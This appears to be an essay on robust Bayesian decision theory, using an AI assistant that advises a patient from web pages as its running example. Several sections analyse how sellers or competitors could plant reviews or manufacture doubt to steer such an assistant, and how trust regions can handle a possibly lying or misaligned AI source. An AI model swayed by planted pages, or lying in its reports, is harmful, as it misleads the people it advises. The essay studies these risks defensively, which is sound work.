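π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, where q can be any prior.

*Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors* (Berger and Berliner, 1986) describes ε as the amount of error in π₀ that the analyst considers possible. For the patient, π₀ gives the treatment a 20% chance of working. If ε is 10%, the prior probability that it works ranges from 0.9 × 20% = 18%, when q gives it no chance of working, to 18% + 10% = 28%, when q gives it a 100% chance.

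Huber's bounds on the posterior, which Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, restate, are

lowest = P / (1 + k × r₀)

highest = (P + k × r₁) / (1 + k × r₁).

Here P is the posterior under the stated prior, and k is ε/(1 − ε). r₁ is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the adviser's overall probability of finding such evidence, and r₀ is the same ratio if the claim is false. For three favourable pages, P is 94.1%, k is 1/9, r₁ is 4.7 and r₀ is 0.07. The posterior is therefore between 93% and 96%, and the adviser recommends switching throughout this range.

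Published examples often give similarly narrow ranges. In one of Sivaganesan's examples, a child scores 115 on an intelligence test with a standard error of 10, in a population with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. With 10% contamination of the prior, the probability that the child's true score is above 100 is between 89% and 91%. Sivaganesan allows only contaminations that keep the prior's single peak and its median in place, which narrows the range.

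The range can be much wider when the evidence is surprising. In another of Sivaganesan's examples, an interval has a 95% posterior probability under the stated prior. When the measurement is close to what that prior predicts, varying the prior keeps this probability between 94.5% and 95.1%. When the measurement is further away, the probability of the corresponding interval ranges from 86% to 96%. Al-Labadi and Evans connect this to prior-data conflict, in which the true value lies where the prior put little probability. They show that the inferences they study are robust to the prior when there is no such conflict, but may not be otherwise.

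The patient would have this problem with a miracle cure whose prior is 0.1% instead of 20%. Three favourable pages would raise the probability to 6%, but with 10% contamination of the prior it could be anywhere from 5% to 88%. Contamination of this size can raise the prior itself to about 10%, a hundred times the original, which almost removes the judgment that the cure is implausible. An adviser who wants to express mild doubt about a very small prior needs a much smaller ε.

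Berger and Berliner also study choosing the prior in the class that makes the observed data most probable. This would be a poor method for an assistant that reads planted pages, because the seller's pages would change the prior as well as the evidence. Three favourable pages are most probable under the prior of 28%, so the adviser would use that prior and raise its posterior to 96%.

### Doubting the pages

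The same formula can express doubt about how the evidence came to exist. In *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026) contaminate the prior and the data model of a machine-learning method separately, with a different ε for each. For the patient, the data model gives three favourable pages a probability of 51.2% if the treatment works and 0.8% if it doesn't. With 10% contamination, each figure keeps nine tenths of its value and can gain up to 10 percentage points:

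- if the treatment works, between 46.1% and 56.1%
- if it doesn't, between 0.7% and 10.7%.

The likelihood ratio can therefore range from 4.3 to 78, and the posterior from 52% to 95%. The table compares the two kinds of doubt at other levels of contamination.

| Contamination (ε) | Posterior if only the prior is in doubt | Posterior if only the data model is in doubt | Advice that fits the data-model range |
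|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 88–94% | Switch |
| 5% | 94–95% | 68–95% | Switch or see the specialist |
| 10% | 93–96% | 52–95% | Any of the three |
| 20% | 92–97% | 33–96% | Any of the three |

The adviser would stop recommending an immediate switch if the posterior fell below 85%. For the range of posteriors to extend below that threshold, doubt about the prior would have to exceed 59%, while doubt about the data model would have to exceed only 1.4%. With 10% doubt about both, the posterior ranges from 49% to 97%, and the bottom of that range is only three points lower than with 10% doubt about the data model alone.

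A contaminated prior leaves the likelihood ratio of 64 unchanged. It changes only the odds before the pages are read, here by a factor of at most about 1.6, and those odds are still multiplied by 64. A contaminated data model can cut the ratio itself to about a fifteenth. An adviser who calls a conclusion robust because it hardly changes across many different priors has therefore gained little protection from planted evidence, since the seller didn't affect the prior.

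The contrast grows with more pages. With ten favourable pages, the contaminated priors all give a posterior of almost 100%. The contaminated data models give posteriors ranging from 19% to almost 100%, because so many pages all agreeing may be a sign that they were planted.

The low end of the data-model range is more believable than the high end. The low end assumes that someone plants praise only for treatments that fail and suppresses it for those that work. The high end assumes that someone plants praise only for treatments that work, which would be an odd marketing strategy. The earlier calculation with a 10% manipulation rate gave 57%, between the two ends, because it assumed that planted pages look the same whether or not the treatment works. An assistant that knows something about sellers should use that knowledge to narrow the class of models, mostly by ruling out the optimistic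 ones.

### One bad page or one bad author

Robust statisticians had a method for handling contaminated data before they turned to priors. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, studied how to choose between two hypotheses when the true data distribution is only near one of the two stated models. His test lowers any observation's likelihood ratio that is above an upper limit to that limit, raises any below a lower limit to that limit, and multiplies the results as usual. He proved that this test has the best worst-case performance over the kinds of neighbourhood he considered around each model.

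Suppose each web page has a 10% chance of being planted, independently of the others. In the worst case, a favourable page's likelihood ratio then drops from 4 to 2.6. Three such pages have a combined ratio of 17, which gives a posterior of 81%, so the adviser recommends the specialist. Ten have a combined ratio above 12,000. The rule guards against a few bad pages among many good ones, so a seller who writes all ten gets past it easily.

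*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) extends the approach to an adversary who can arbitrarily corrupt a fraction ε of the data, and controls the false-alarm rate whatever rule the analyst uses to stop collecting data. That would suit an assistant that stops searching once it is confident enough. The guarantee still depends on the adversary corrupting no more than that fraction, so the adviser has to decide whether ε describes the chance that any one page is bad or the chance that a single author wrote them all. For a promoted treatment, the second is more worrying.

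### How closely to read

How much detail the adviser uses also matters. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, begin with a reassuring example. A bag holds 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads, so the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is about 91%. If the analyst thinks there are 100 coins, or if the fair ones are slightly unbalanced, the answer hardly changes.

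With continuous data the result can be the opposite. Owhadi and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, an arbitrarily small change to the model can produce any posterior the analyst likes, even with a lot of data. This happens because any exact observation is very improbable under every model, so a tiny amount of contamination placed right on that observation outweighs everything else. They suggest that learning from data conflicts with being robust to errors in the model.

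Text has the same property. Suppose the probability that an honest reviewer would write a particular page, word for word, is one in a million if the treatment works and one in four million if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 4 and the posterior is 50%, but contamination of 0.001% allows any posterior from 2% to 92%. If the adviser instead records only that the page is favourable, contamination of that size has no visible effect. Reducing a page to a few broad features discards information, including stylistic clues that someone planted it, but it makes the conclusion depend much less on a data model that nobody could specify exactly.

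### What to do with a range

When analysts don't know how much contamination to allow for, Caprio and colleagues recommend reporting results over a grid of plausible values, as the table above does. If analysts know something about the field, they suggest setting the data model's ε to an upper bound on the expected share of corrupted observations. An analyst with held-out data can instead raise ε until the stated uncertainty proves wide enough. This last method is weak against planted evidence because sellers may not have manipulated the held-out cases.

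To turn a range of posteriors into advice, the adviser still needs a decision rule such as maxmin or minimax regret. But the range is useful to the patient even without one, because it shows that the answer depends on who wrote the pages and that further research into how often such treatments work would hardly change it.

### When a source may be lying

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, go from doubt about a source directly to a decision. In their model, an adviser sees evidence about the state of the world and reports a probability for each possible state. With a known probability α the adviser is honest and reports its real belief. Otherwise it can report anything, and it may base the lie on what it really believes. (This α is unrelated to the pessimism weight in the Hurwicz rule, although the two play similar mathematical roles.) The decision-maker may also have private information,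 and chooses the policy with the highest value of

α × (expected payoff if the source is honest) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff that any way of lying could cause).

This is less severe than a maxmin rule that treats every source as a possible enemy, because the worst case has a weight of only 1 − α. Because the decision-maker cannot rule out any particular form of misbehavior, Dworczak and Smolin assume that a dishonest source wants to do as much harm as possible, but they don't claim that this is its real aim.

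Their main theorem is that every optimal policy is equivalent to using a trust region, which is a connected set of beliefs. If the reported belief lies inside the region, the decision-maker accepts it, combines it with any private information by Bayes' rule, and chooses the best action. If the report lies outside, the decision-maker acts as if the source had reported the closest belief on the region's boundary. The closest belief is the one that would reduce the decision-maker's expected payoff least if the original report were true.

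The proof uses the fact that a dishonest source can send any message. The harm it can do therefore depends only on which responses are available, not on which message triggers each one. Once the decision-maker has chosen a set of responses, it should match them to messages in the way that works best when the source is honest, which means taking a report at face value where possible and otherwise using the nearest available response. The decision-maker must still choose how many responses to allow, because a larger trust region increases both the gain from an honest source and the loss from a dishonest one.

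The policy is also consistent with ordinary Bayesian updating against a clever liar. When there are finitely many possible reports and private signals, Dworczak and Smolin prove that the policy is the best response to every report under some lying strategy. The liar never sends reports from the interior of the region, because more extreme ones do more damage, so interior reports can be fully believed. Honest and dishonest sources both send extreme reports, in proportions that make the boundary belief correct. The guarantee already assumes that the liar knows the policy, so a developer could publish the policy without weakening the guarantee.

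### How wide is the trust region?

A simple example, which is not in the paper but follows from its equations, shows the sizes involved. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 50%, an honest source is equally likely to report any probability from 0 to 100%, and the adviser must state its own probability. The adviser's loss is the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

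By symmetry, the trust region runs from some lower limit a to 1 − a. A liar who believes that the claim is probably true does most harm by reporting a very low probability, and one who believes that it is probably false does most harm by reporting a very high one. For the policy to be a best response, a must equal the average real belief behind all the reports at or below it:

[α × a²/2 + (1 − α) × 3/8] / [α × a + (1 − α)/2] = a.

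The 3/8 is the liar's average belief of 3/4 in the cases where it reports low, multiplied by the one half of cases in which it does so. Rearranging gives

4αa² + 4(1 − α)a − 3(1 − α) = 0.

The table gives the solution for several values of α, and the expected loss if a dishonest source does its worst.

| Probability that the source is honest | Trust region | Loss if the adviser ignores the source | Loss if it believes every report | Loss with the trust region |
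|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45–55% | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.247 |
| 75% | 36–64% | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.233 |
| 90% | 24–76% | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.203 |
| 99% | 8–92% | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.172 |

At α = 90%, the adviser treats a report of 95% as 76%. Out of every 1,000 reports, about 215 are honest reports above 76%, averaging 88%. Another 50 come from liars who report high because they believe the claim is probably false. Their real belief averages 25%. The average belief behind all 265 reports is 76%.

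Clipping helps most at intermediate levels of trust. At 75% trust, believing everything the source says is worse than ignoring it, but an adviser who clips can still learn a little. At 99%, clipping has almost no benefit on average, although it still reduces the damage when the source is dishonest. Clipping also limits how high the adviser's probability can go. Halving the gap between that limit and certainty requires dishonesty to be about four times rarer, so even a source that is honest 99.9% of the time can raise the probability only to 97%.

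Dworczak and Smolin get the same formula in an example about medical triage. A doctor decides whether to order further tests after interviewing the patient and seeing an AI system's reading of an X-ray. When testing a sick patient and not testing a healthy one are equally valuable, the trust region is the one in the table. When getting the decision right for sick patients matters more, the region moves upwards, so the doctor trusts high reports more and low ones less. If the two are equally valuable and the AI system may be misaligned, its report alone is never enough to justify testing, and the doctor's own evidence can always outweigh it, however confident the report is.

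### How honest does a source have to be?

For a question with two possible answers, a source is worthless in the worst case unless it is honest more than half the time. Suppose it is honest 40% of the time (α = 40%). A dishonest source can tell the truth in one sixth of the remaining cases and reverse it in the rest, so that the source is right half the time and its reports carry no information. Believing the opposite of each report doesn't help either, because a dishonest source doesn't have to keep reversing the truth.

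A less honest source can still be useful when there are more possible answers. Suppose a fully informed source names which of three equally likely diseases a patient has, and α is again 40%. Whatever the liar does, the source is right at least 40% of the time, compared with 33% for a blind guess. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible states, the threshold for α above which a source can help is between 1/N and one half. Where it falls in that range depends on what the source can know. If the source's possible beliefs are spread evenly around a central point, every belief has an opposite that a liar can report instead. The threshold is then one half, however many states there are.

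These thresholds also assume that the decision-maker can make use of small changes in belief. With only two actions and no private information, the best policy is nearly always all-or-nothing. Let G be the average gain from taking the second action when an honest report favours it, counting other reports as zero, and let L be the average loss from taking it when an honest report opposes it. The decision-maker should believe every report if α is above

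max(L, G) / (L + G)

and none if α is below it. The threshold is one half when L and G are equal, and it rises as they move apart.

For the patient, L is much larger than G. Suppose the source is a website that summarises three independent reviews, and the patient can only stay or switch. All three reviews are favourable about 11% of the time, and switching is then worth +7.1, so G is 0.77. Every other result counts against switching, and L is 30.8. The patient should act on the summary only if the probability that the website is honest is at least 97.6%.

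If we put the specialist back on the list, the assistant should still ignore the website when α is below about 92%. A favourable summary should lead it to recommend switching only when α is above about 98.5%, and to recommend the specialist when α is between the two thresholds. In that middle range, the assistant acts as though its belief were somewhere between 60% and 85%, although an honest favourable summary would justify 94%. Clipping the belief in this way requires an action suited to an intermediate belief, such as recommending the specialist. Dworczak and Smolin similarly suggest that, in practice, an AI system's recommendations of unusually aggressive action should either be cut back to the nearest approved one or trigger extra tests or human sign-off.

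These limits allow switching if the chance of dishonesty is at most 1.5%, and seeing the specialist if it is at most about 8%. These thresholds are almost the same as the manipulation rates at which the expected-utility adviser changed its advice. Because most treatments like this one fail, a seller who praises everything already does close to the maximum harm, and the worst possible liar is hardly more dangerous to this patient.

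### From an AI adviser to a web page

In *Robust Trust*, a person makes a decision with advice from an AI system that may be lying. When an AI assistant reads a web page, the assistant takes the person's role and the page's author takes the AI system's. The mathematics doesn't depend on who fills which role, and Dworczak and Smolin mention another use, in which an enemy may intercept and alter messages between allies. But some of their assumptions fit a web page less well.

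They assume that the decision-maker knows how often an honest source would report each belief. A hospital could estimate this for an X-ray system by running it on thousands of old images. Web pages seldom give probabilities, so the assistant has to translate "most patients saw a dramatic improvement" into a number and guess how often honest pages use such language. If honest pages in the field are usually that enthusiastic, the phrase may be no stronger evidence than a mild report.

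The decision-maker's private information also has to be independent of the source's, given the truth. A doctor's interview with a patient may meet this condition, but an assistant's background knowledge may not, because its training data could have included the same seller's pages, as may have happened with the preprints about bixonimania. The assistant would then treat its own memory as independent support for a claim that came from the same source.

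A more important difference is that the model is too pessimistic about a seller's motives. A seller wants the patient to buy the treatment, and gains nothing by publishing a bad review of a treatment that works. If the prior is even and a dishonest source always pushes the adviser's belief as high as it can, the adviser should take low reports at face value and clip high ones at the limit c that solves αc² − 2c + 1 = 0. That limit is 67% when α is 75%, 76% when α is 90%, and 91% when α is 99%, close to the limits in the table.

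The rest of the policy changes. There is no lower limit, and the source no longer has to be honest at least half the time. Even if α is 25%, a glowing report can raise the adviser's belief from 50% to 54%, and an unfavourable one counts in full. So an assistant that knows which way a source is likely to lie can learn more from it than the general theorem suggests. But it has to be right about the direction, because a competitor of the seller would want to push the belief down. Dworczak and Smolin report that Alonso and Padró i Miquel studied public opinion under pressure from two such opposed parties, and found that citizens again believe moderate messages and discount extreme ones in either direction.

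### What if nobody knows α?

The theorem takes α as given, and nothing in the model helps to estimate it. If the adviser is willing to assign probabilities to the possible values of α, only their average matters, as with the manipulation rate, because the quantity that the policy maximizes is linear in α. For example, if the adviser gives equal weight to 75% and 99%, it should use the trust region for 87%.

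An adviser that will say only that α is between 75% and 99% might instead guard against the lower figure. The trust region is then 36% to 64%, the same as if the source were known to be honest 75% of the time. The result depends only on the bottom of the range, just as the maxmin adviser's recommendation depended on the highest manipulation rate it allowed.

In this example, it is safer to underestimate a source's honesty than to overestimate it by the same amount. Suppose the adviser uses the region for 99% when the source is honest only 75% of the time. Its worst-case expected loss is 0.284, which is higher than the 0.250 from ignoring the source. If it instead uses the region for 75% when the source is honest 99% of the time, its expected loss is 0.199. That is more than the 0.172 it could have had, but still well below 0.250. This asymmetry comes from squared-error loss and an even prior,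 and it could reverse in a decision where missing a good option is very harmful.

A fixed α also makes more sense for some sources than for others. A medical journal with a long record has something like a stable rate of honesty, even if it is hard to measure. A website created last month to discuss one treatment has no record, and its author knew which treatment it was for before writing it. For such a page, α is mostly a judgment about the market. Like the manipulation rate, it may depend on whether the treatment works, although the model assumes it doesn't.

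### Limiting what a source can decide

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers a designer who delegates treatment decisions to an AI system without assigning a probability that it is honest. The system may be working for or against the patients. The designer uses the Hurwicz rule, which takes a weighted average of the best case, where the system is on the patients' side and the facts are favourable, and the worst case, where both are against them. The formula resembles the one in *Robust Trust*, but the weight on the worst case expresses a preference rather than a claim about the system that could be wrong.

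The designer also uses different safeguards, limiting what information the system receives and fixing the share of patients it can treat, rather than discounting what it reports. In one example, a treatment helps 4/9 of a group (payoff +1) and harms the rest (payoff −1), and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. If the system receives unlimited information and has to treat 4/9 of the group, it might pick exactly the patients who benefit, for a payoff of +4/9, or only patients who are harmed, for −4/9. The weighted payoff is −1/9, so the designer would do better to treat nobody.

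The designer can improve on that by withholding any information that would identify patients with less than a one-third chance of benefiting, and letting the system treat only a sixth of the group. The best case is now +1/6 and the worst is −1/18, for a weighted payoff of +1/36. The restriction works because it prevents a hostile system from finding the people who are sure to be harmed, while still letting a system on the patients' side find those who are sure to benefit.

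In *Robust Trust*, the decision-maker never gains by sharing private information with the source. An assistant can limit what it reveals to a seller, even though it can't control what the seller knows about medicine. If it puts a patient's fears and test results into a search query, it may help a dishonest site tailor its reply.

When patients fall into several groups, Fudenberg and Liang find that a cautious designer should rely on the system only for groups where the decision is close. In their example, the treatment helps 4/9 of the youngest patients, 7/10 of the middle group and 1/10 of the oldest. As the designer becomes more cautious, they stop relying on the system first for the oldest group, then for the middle one, and last for the youngest, whose success rate is nearest to the break-even point of one half. Where the known success rate clearly favors one decision, a hostile system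 can do a lot of damage by overturning it, and a helpful system can improve on it less.

The 20% prior is far below the 80% that would justify switching without a test, so the patient's question is not close by this standard. An assistant that applied the same principle to web pages might rely on them to choose between two similar running shoes, but not to decide whether someone should give up a treatment that works.

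## Can an opponent exploit a cautious adviser?

An adviser who ignores web pages on serious questions is hard for a seller to fool, but a cautious adviser may also turn down a guaranteed gain or pay to avoid free information. Critics have used such cases to argue that nobody should make decisions using a set of probabilities. Their examples mostly involve bets on coins and urns, where nobody is trying to mislead the adviser, whereas an assistant also has to deal with people who would profit from making it doubt.

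### Two bets that pay together

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets on the same claim H, for example that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers bet A, then immediately offers bet B.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

The adviser knows from the start that both bets are coming, learns nothing about H between them, and cares only about money. If it has a single probability for H, it accepts A when that probability is below 60% and B when it is above 40%, so it always takes at least one. Suppose instead that it has a set of probabilities ranging from 10% to 80%. Bet A then has an expected value between −$5 and +$12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and +$10. A maxmin adviser that considers each bet separately refuses both and misses the certain $5 it would get by accepting both.

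Elga holds that refusing both bets is irrational whatever one thinks of H. He admits he has no further argument for this and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly. He then looks for a sensible rule that uses a set of probabilities and still forbids refusing both.

An adviser could bet as if the probability were at the midpoint of the range, here 45%. It would then take both bets, but it would also put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Anyone who thinks the evidence is too vague for an exact probability should find an exact price just as odd. Minimax regret has the same drawback, which is the precision that Elga complains about. When there are only two options and one uncertain claim, the option with the smaller maximum regret is always the one that is better at the midpoint, so an adviser using minimax regret takes at least one of the bets.

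The adviser could also let its choices change its beliefs. After refusing A, it would narrow its range to 60% to 80% and then accept B. Elga objects that, on this view, putting on a rain poncho should make someone confident that it will rain. Alternatively, the adviser could plan to accept B when it refuses A. Elga objects that B has the same consequences whether or not the adviser has just refused A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

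### Seeing the second bet coming

The maxmin adviser refused bet A because it valued the bet as if B did not exist. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler works out what happens if the adviser anticipates its later choice about B. If it has accepted A, it will add B, because holding both guarantees $5 while holding A alone has a worst-case expected value of −$5. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B and end up with nothing. Accepting A is worth $5 and refusing it is worth $0, so the adviser accepts.

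Chandler proves that a maxmin (technically, Γ-maximin) adviser with foresight takes at least one of the bets, whatever its range. The proof assumes that the adviser knows the whole set-up, expects to choose rationally later, and remembers what it has done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sahlin and Weirich replied similarly, and Elga accepted the point in an erratum.

An assistant may not have this foresight. Suppose a farmer asks about a crop that does well in wet years and then, in a new conversation, about one that does well in dry years. Together the crops would make a profit in any year, but a maxmin assistant that evaluates each crop separately could advise against both.

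Chandler shows that even with foresight, an adviser can refuse both bets if it uses E-admissibility, which allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. It can refuse A by following the committee member at 80%, who wants only bet B, and then refuse B by following the member at 10%. Levi accepted this consequence of his rule and did not think the adviser had to follow the same member both times. Elga quotes Teddy Seidenfeld, who would not say whether refusing both sides of a bet is cowardly but was sure that cowards can be rational.

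### When information makes an adviser less sure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a coin example from the philosopher Roger White to explain a second problem. The adviser knows nothing about whether a claim X is true. Someone who does know paints over the markings on a fair coin, so that only his writing will show. He writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, then tosses the coin.

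Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly 50%. If the coin lands with "X" showing, it has landed heads only if X is true, so the probability of heads is now the probability of X, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. If "not X" shows, the probability of heads is the probability that X is false, which could also be anything. Whichever side the adviser sees, the probability widens from exactly 50% to the full range, an effect called dilation.

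Each committee member has reasoned correctly. They agreed about the coin and disagreed about X, and the toss has linked the two questions. This causes a problem when the adviser has to act. Suppose it is offered a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before it looks at the coin, the bet is worth $2.50. After it looks, the worst case is −$10, so a maxmin adviser refuses. If it foresees this, it will pay up to $2.50 not to look.

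An expected-utility adviser never has a reason to refuse free information. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that such information cannot lower the expected value of the adviser's decision, roughly because the adviser can always ignore what it learns.

A web page can have the same effect as the coin. Suppose a treatment has such a long record that the adviser puts the probability that it will work for the patient at exactly 90%. Switching at once is then worth +5 and seeing the specialist +3. The adviser finds an unsigned review whose author could be honest and right 80% of the time, hostile and right only 20% of the time, or anything in between. Whether the review is favourable or unfavourable, the posterior probability that the treatment will work is between 69% and 97%.

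In both cases a maxmin adviser now sends the patient to the specialist, because switching has a worst case of −5.4. An adviser using minimax regret does the same. By the adviser's initial figures, reading the review leaves the patient 2 points worse off whatever the review contains, so an adviser who foresaw this would not read it. An expected-utility adviser who thought the author equally likely to lean either way would keep its 90% estimate and recommend switching.

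Chandler notes that Seidenfeld criticised the maxmin rule because it can give free information a negative value. E-admissibility lets the adviser keep recommending the switch after reading the review, since switching is still best for any posterior above 85%. An adviser who follows one committee member throughout has no reason to avoid information, because Good's result applies to each member separately. But the adviser is also free to follow different members, which is what allowed it to refuse both of Elga's bets.

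### Plans that an adviser will not keep

The adviser avoids looking at the coin so that it won't change its recommendation. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) argues that such conflicts show ambiguity aversion to be irrational. Its examples use a larger urn with the same proportions as Ellsberg's, so the results are the same with his thirty red marbles and sixty blue or yellow ones.

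With a prize of $10, a maxmin adviser values a ticket on blue or yellow at $6.67 and one on red or yellow at $3.33. Now someone draws a marble and announces that it isn't yellow. The probability of red is then between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of blue is between 0 and 2/3, so the adviser would rather bet on red.

An opponent can make the adviser pay for this reversal. Suppose a ticket that pays on red or yellow is free, while a flexible ticket costs a few cents. The flexible ticket pays on yellow and on one other color, red or blue, which the holder picks after hearing whether the marble is yellow. The adviser buys the flexible ticket, intending to pick blue. When it hears that the marble isn't yellow, it picks red instead, so it has paid for the same bet it could have had for free.

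If the adviser instead forces itself to keep to its plan, its choices can depend on money it has already spent or saved. Suppose it has a ticket that lets it choose red or blue once it knows that the marble isn't yellow, and for a fee it can make the ticket pay on yellow too. If the fee is $3, its best plan is to pay and then choose blue, but if the fee is $4, its best plan is to keep the money and choose red. Its choice between red and blue changes even though it has the same information and the same prize in both cases. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person would be embarrassed by this once someone explained it.

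Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, argues that a cautious adviser would not be exploited. A theory can do at most two of three things: allow any attitude to ambiguity, make choices depend only on what can still happen, and ensure that people always want to carry out their plans. Expected utility gives up the first. He regards preferring to give up one of the others as a matter of taste.

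Siniscalchi also denies that such advisers dislike information in itself. Suppose an adviser must choose between a ticket that pays if a marble is red or yellow and one that pays only if it is blue, and can first find out whether the marble is yellow. If the adviser could commit to a plan in advance, it would choose the blue ticket on hearing "not yellow" and the red-or-yellow ticket on hearing "yellow". Its worst expected value would then be $6.67, compared with $3.33 if it had to choose without finding out. If it couldn't commit, it would choose the red-or-yellow ticket in either case, and the information would add nothing. Siniscalchi concludes that information is valuable but can leave the adviser unable to keep to a plan, so refusing it can be a reasonable trade.

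Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the critics have misdescribed the plans. In his example, an investor knows that a new drug has a one-third chance of performing at the regular level, but doesn't know how the remaining two-thirds divides between good and bad. The critics assume she has planned for exactly two announcements, "bad" and "not bad". If the company might also publish its full results, or nothing at all, her initial choice was not a plan for hearing "not bad", and she can choose differently when she hears it without contradicting herself. Hill proves that if she knows these are the only two possible announcements, consistency restricts her set of probabilities to a form that doesn't produce Ellsberg's choices.

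He also proves that a consistent maxmin adviser refuses information only when it would displace other information the adviser expected to receive. For example, the investor may refuse to learn whether the drug's performance is bad if learning this would prevent her from learning whether it is regular.

Awkwardly, this defence means that the investor's probabilities for the drug can depend on whether she has decided to look. Hill compares this to insurance, where the chance of damage may depend on whether one is insured. But insured people may take less care, which changes the chance of damage, whereas opening a web page cannot change whether a treatment works. Similarly, the person who puts on a poncho becomes confident of rain, though the poncho cannot affect the weather.

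### Fixing the policy in advance

Some philosophers, including David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, defend resolute choice, which means carrying out a good plan even when one now prefers to do something else. They point out that people who keep their plans can do better by their own standards. Elga replies that, for someone who sees nothing bad in breaking a plan, a rule against breaking plans is as arbitrary as a rule against breaking mirrors.

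His objection is weaker when applied to an assistant. A developer can choose a policy for reading reviews before any patient asks, and train the assistant to follow it. The developer only needs to know which policy works best, not whether a rational person would feel bound by it. With the unsigned review, the policy with the best worst case is to recommend switching regardless of the review's content, and that policy is worth +5.

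The policy does better because the developer considers one author at a time. An adviser who looks for the worst case after reading assumes that a favourable review came from the hostile author and an unfavourable one from the honest author, but no single author can be both. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite work by Ozdenoren and Peck that models these situations as games against a malevolent Nature, in which the right way to update depends on when Nature can act. If a seller can replace the review after seeing how the assistant reacts, it is more reasonable to imagine a new opponent at each step.

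A maxmin adviser who found three favourable pages and thought m was between 1% and 10% would give the same advice even if it had to commit in advance. A policy of recommending the specialist after three favourable pages and staying otherwise gains about 330 points per 1,000 patients who ask if m is 1%, and loses about 70 if m is 10%. A maxmin developer would reject it because telling everyone to stay never loses anything. Sellers can also study a fixed policy. The trust region of Dworczak and Smolin keeps its guarantee when the liar knows the policy, but if the adviser were simply instructed to ignore unsigned reviews, sellers would learn to sign theirs.

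### Manufacturing doubt

Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the choices Ellsberg described to suspicion of whoever offers the bet. They consider this suspicion a mistake when nobody can influence the odds. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 95% of the people who failed to combine known probabilities correctly were averse to ambiguity, while 96% of those who succeeded were indifferent to it. When somebody can influence the odds, they recommend using game theory, which takes account of what that person wants.

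The patient is in that position, but with opponents on both sides. The seller wants the assistant to believe the three favourable pages, and the maker of the patient's current treatment wants it to doubt them. The maker has a much easier task, because it is easier to make a maxmin adviser doubt a claim than believe it.

Suppose the adviser thinks that m is between 1% and 5%. In the worst case, the treatment has a 70% chance of working and seeing the specialist is worth +1.0, so a maxmin adviser recommends the visit. The competitor then publishes an article alleging that companies in this field buy reviews, or posts a few clumsy fake reviews praising the new treatment for the adviser to notice. If the adviser can no longer rule out that m is 10%, the worst case for the visit is −0.3, and the adviser tells the patient to stay. The advice changes when the top of the adviser's range for m passes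 about 8.5%.

The competitor only had to make a higher manipulation rate seem possible. It did not have to convince anyone that the treatment fails, or even that somebody probably planted the three pages. To get the same result from an expected-utility adviser who starts at 5%, the competitor would have to convince the adviser that there was at least a 70% chance the true rate was 10%.

If the treatment is good, the competitor has blocked it without making a false claim about it. This may be easy to do, since some assistants already dismiss genuine products in tests with no planted evidence. One defence is to treat accusations of planting as evidence that may itself be planted, and to raise the upper limit on m only for reasons as good as those required to lower it. This requires deciding which values of m belong in the set, and a maxmin adviser has no rule for that.

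Doubt can also help the seller. Suppose the adviser cannot rule out a 0.12% probability that the seller's invented claim about liver damage is true, and the patient would rate that harm at −10,000. The worst-case expected value of staying is then −12, slightly worse than the −11.7 for switching when m is 10%. If no specialist is available, a maxmin adviser will tell the patient to switch, however unlikely it thinks the claim is. This is a mild version of Pascal's mugging, in which the mugger needs only a probability that the victim can't rule out.

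### Changing the list of options

An adviser using minimax regret resists manufactured doubt better, since it keeps recommending the specialist until the top of the range is almost 90%. But an opponent can influence it by changing the options on its list. In the earlier example, adding a rival treatment changed its advice from the specialist to staying, although it did not recommend the rival. (This assumes the patient cannot take up the rival after the visit.) A competitor could therefore try to block the specialist by inventing such a treatment, and a seller could undo the effect by hiding a real one.

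A seller can also get the patient to switch at once by adding an option. Suppose it advertises a premium version of its treatment, worth +30 if the treatment works and −80 if it doesn't, and the offer expires before the patient could see a specialist. With m between 1% and 10%, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Expected utility at m = 1% | Expected utility at m = 10% | Largest regret without the offer | Largest regret with the offer |
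|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 16.6 |
| See the specialist | +2.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 13.8 |
| Switch now | +3.9 | −11.7 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Premium version | +16.6 | −17.7 | not on the list | 17.7 |

The adviser recommends the specialist without the offer, but with it recommends switching to the ordinary version, which now has the smallest maximum regret. The seller doesn't have to sell a premium version or even have one. A maxmin adviser would still recommend staying, and an expected-utility adviser with m at 5.5% would still recommend the specialist.

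Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that robust choices legitimately depend on context and can violate the usual consistency conditions. That may be right when the list of options is genuine, but an assistant that takes its list from search results would have to verify each option before including it in the comparison.

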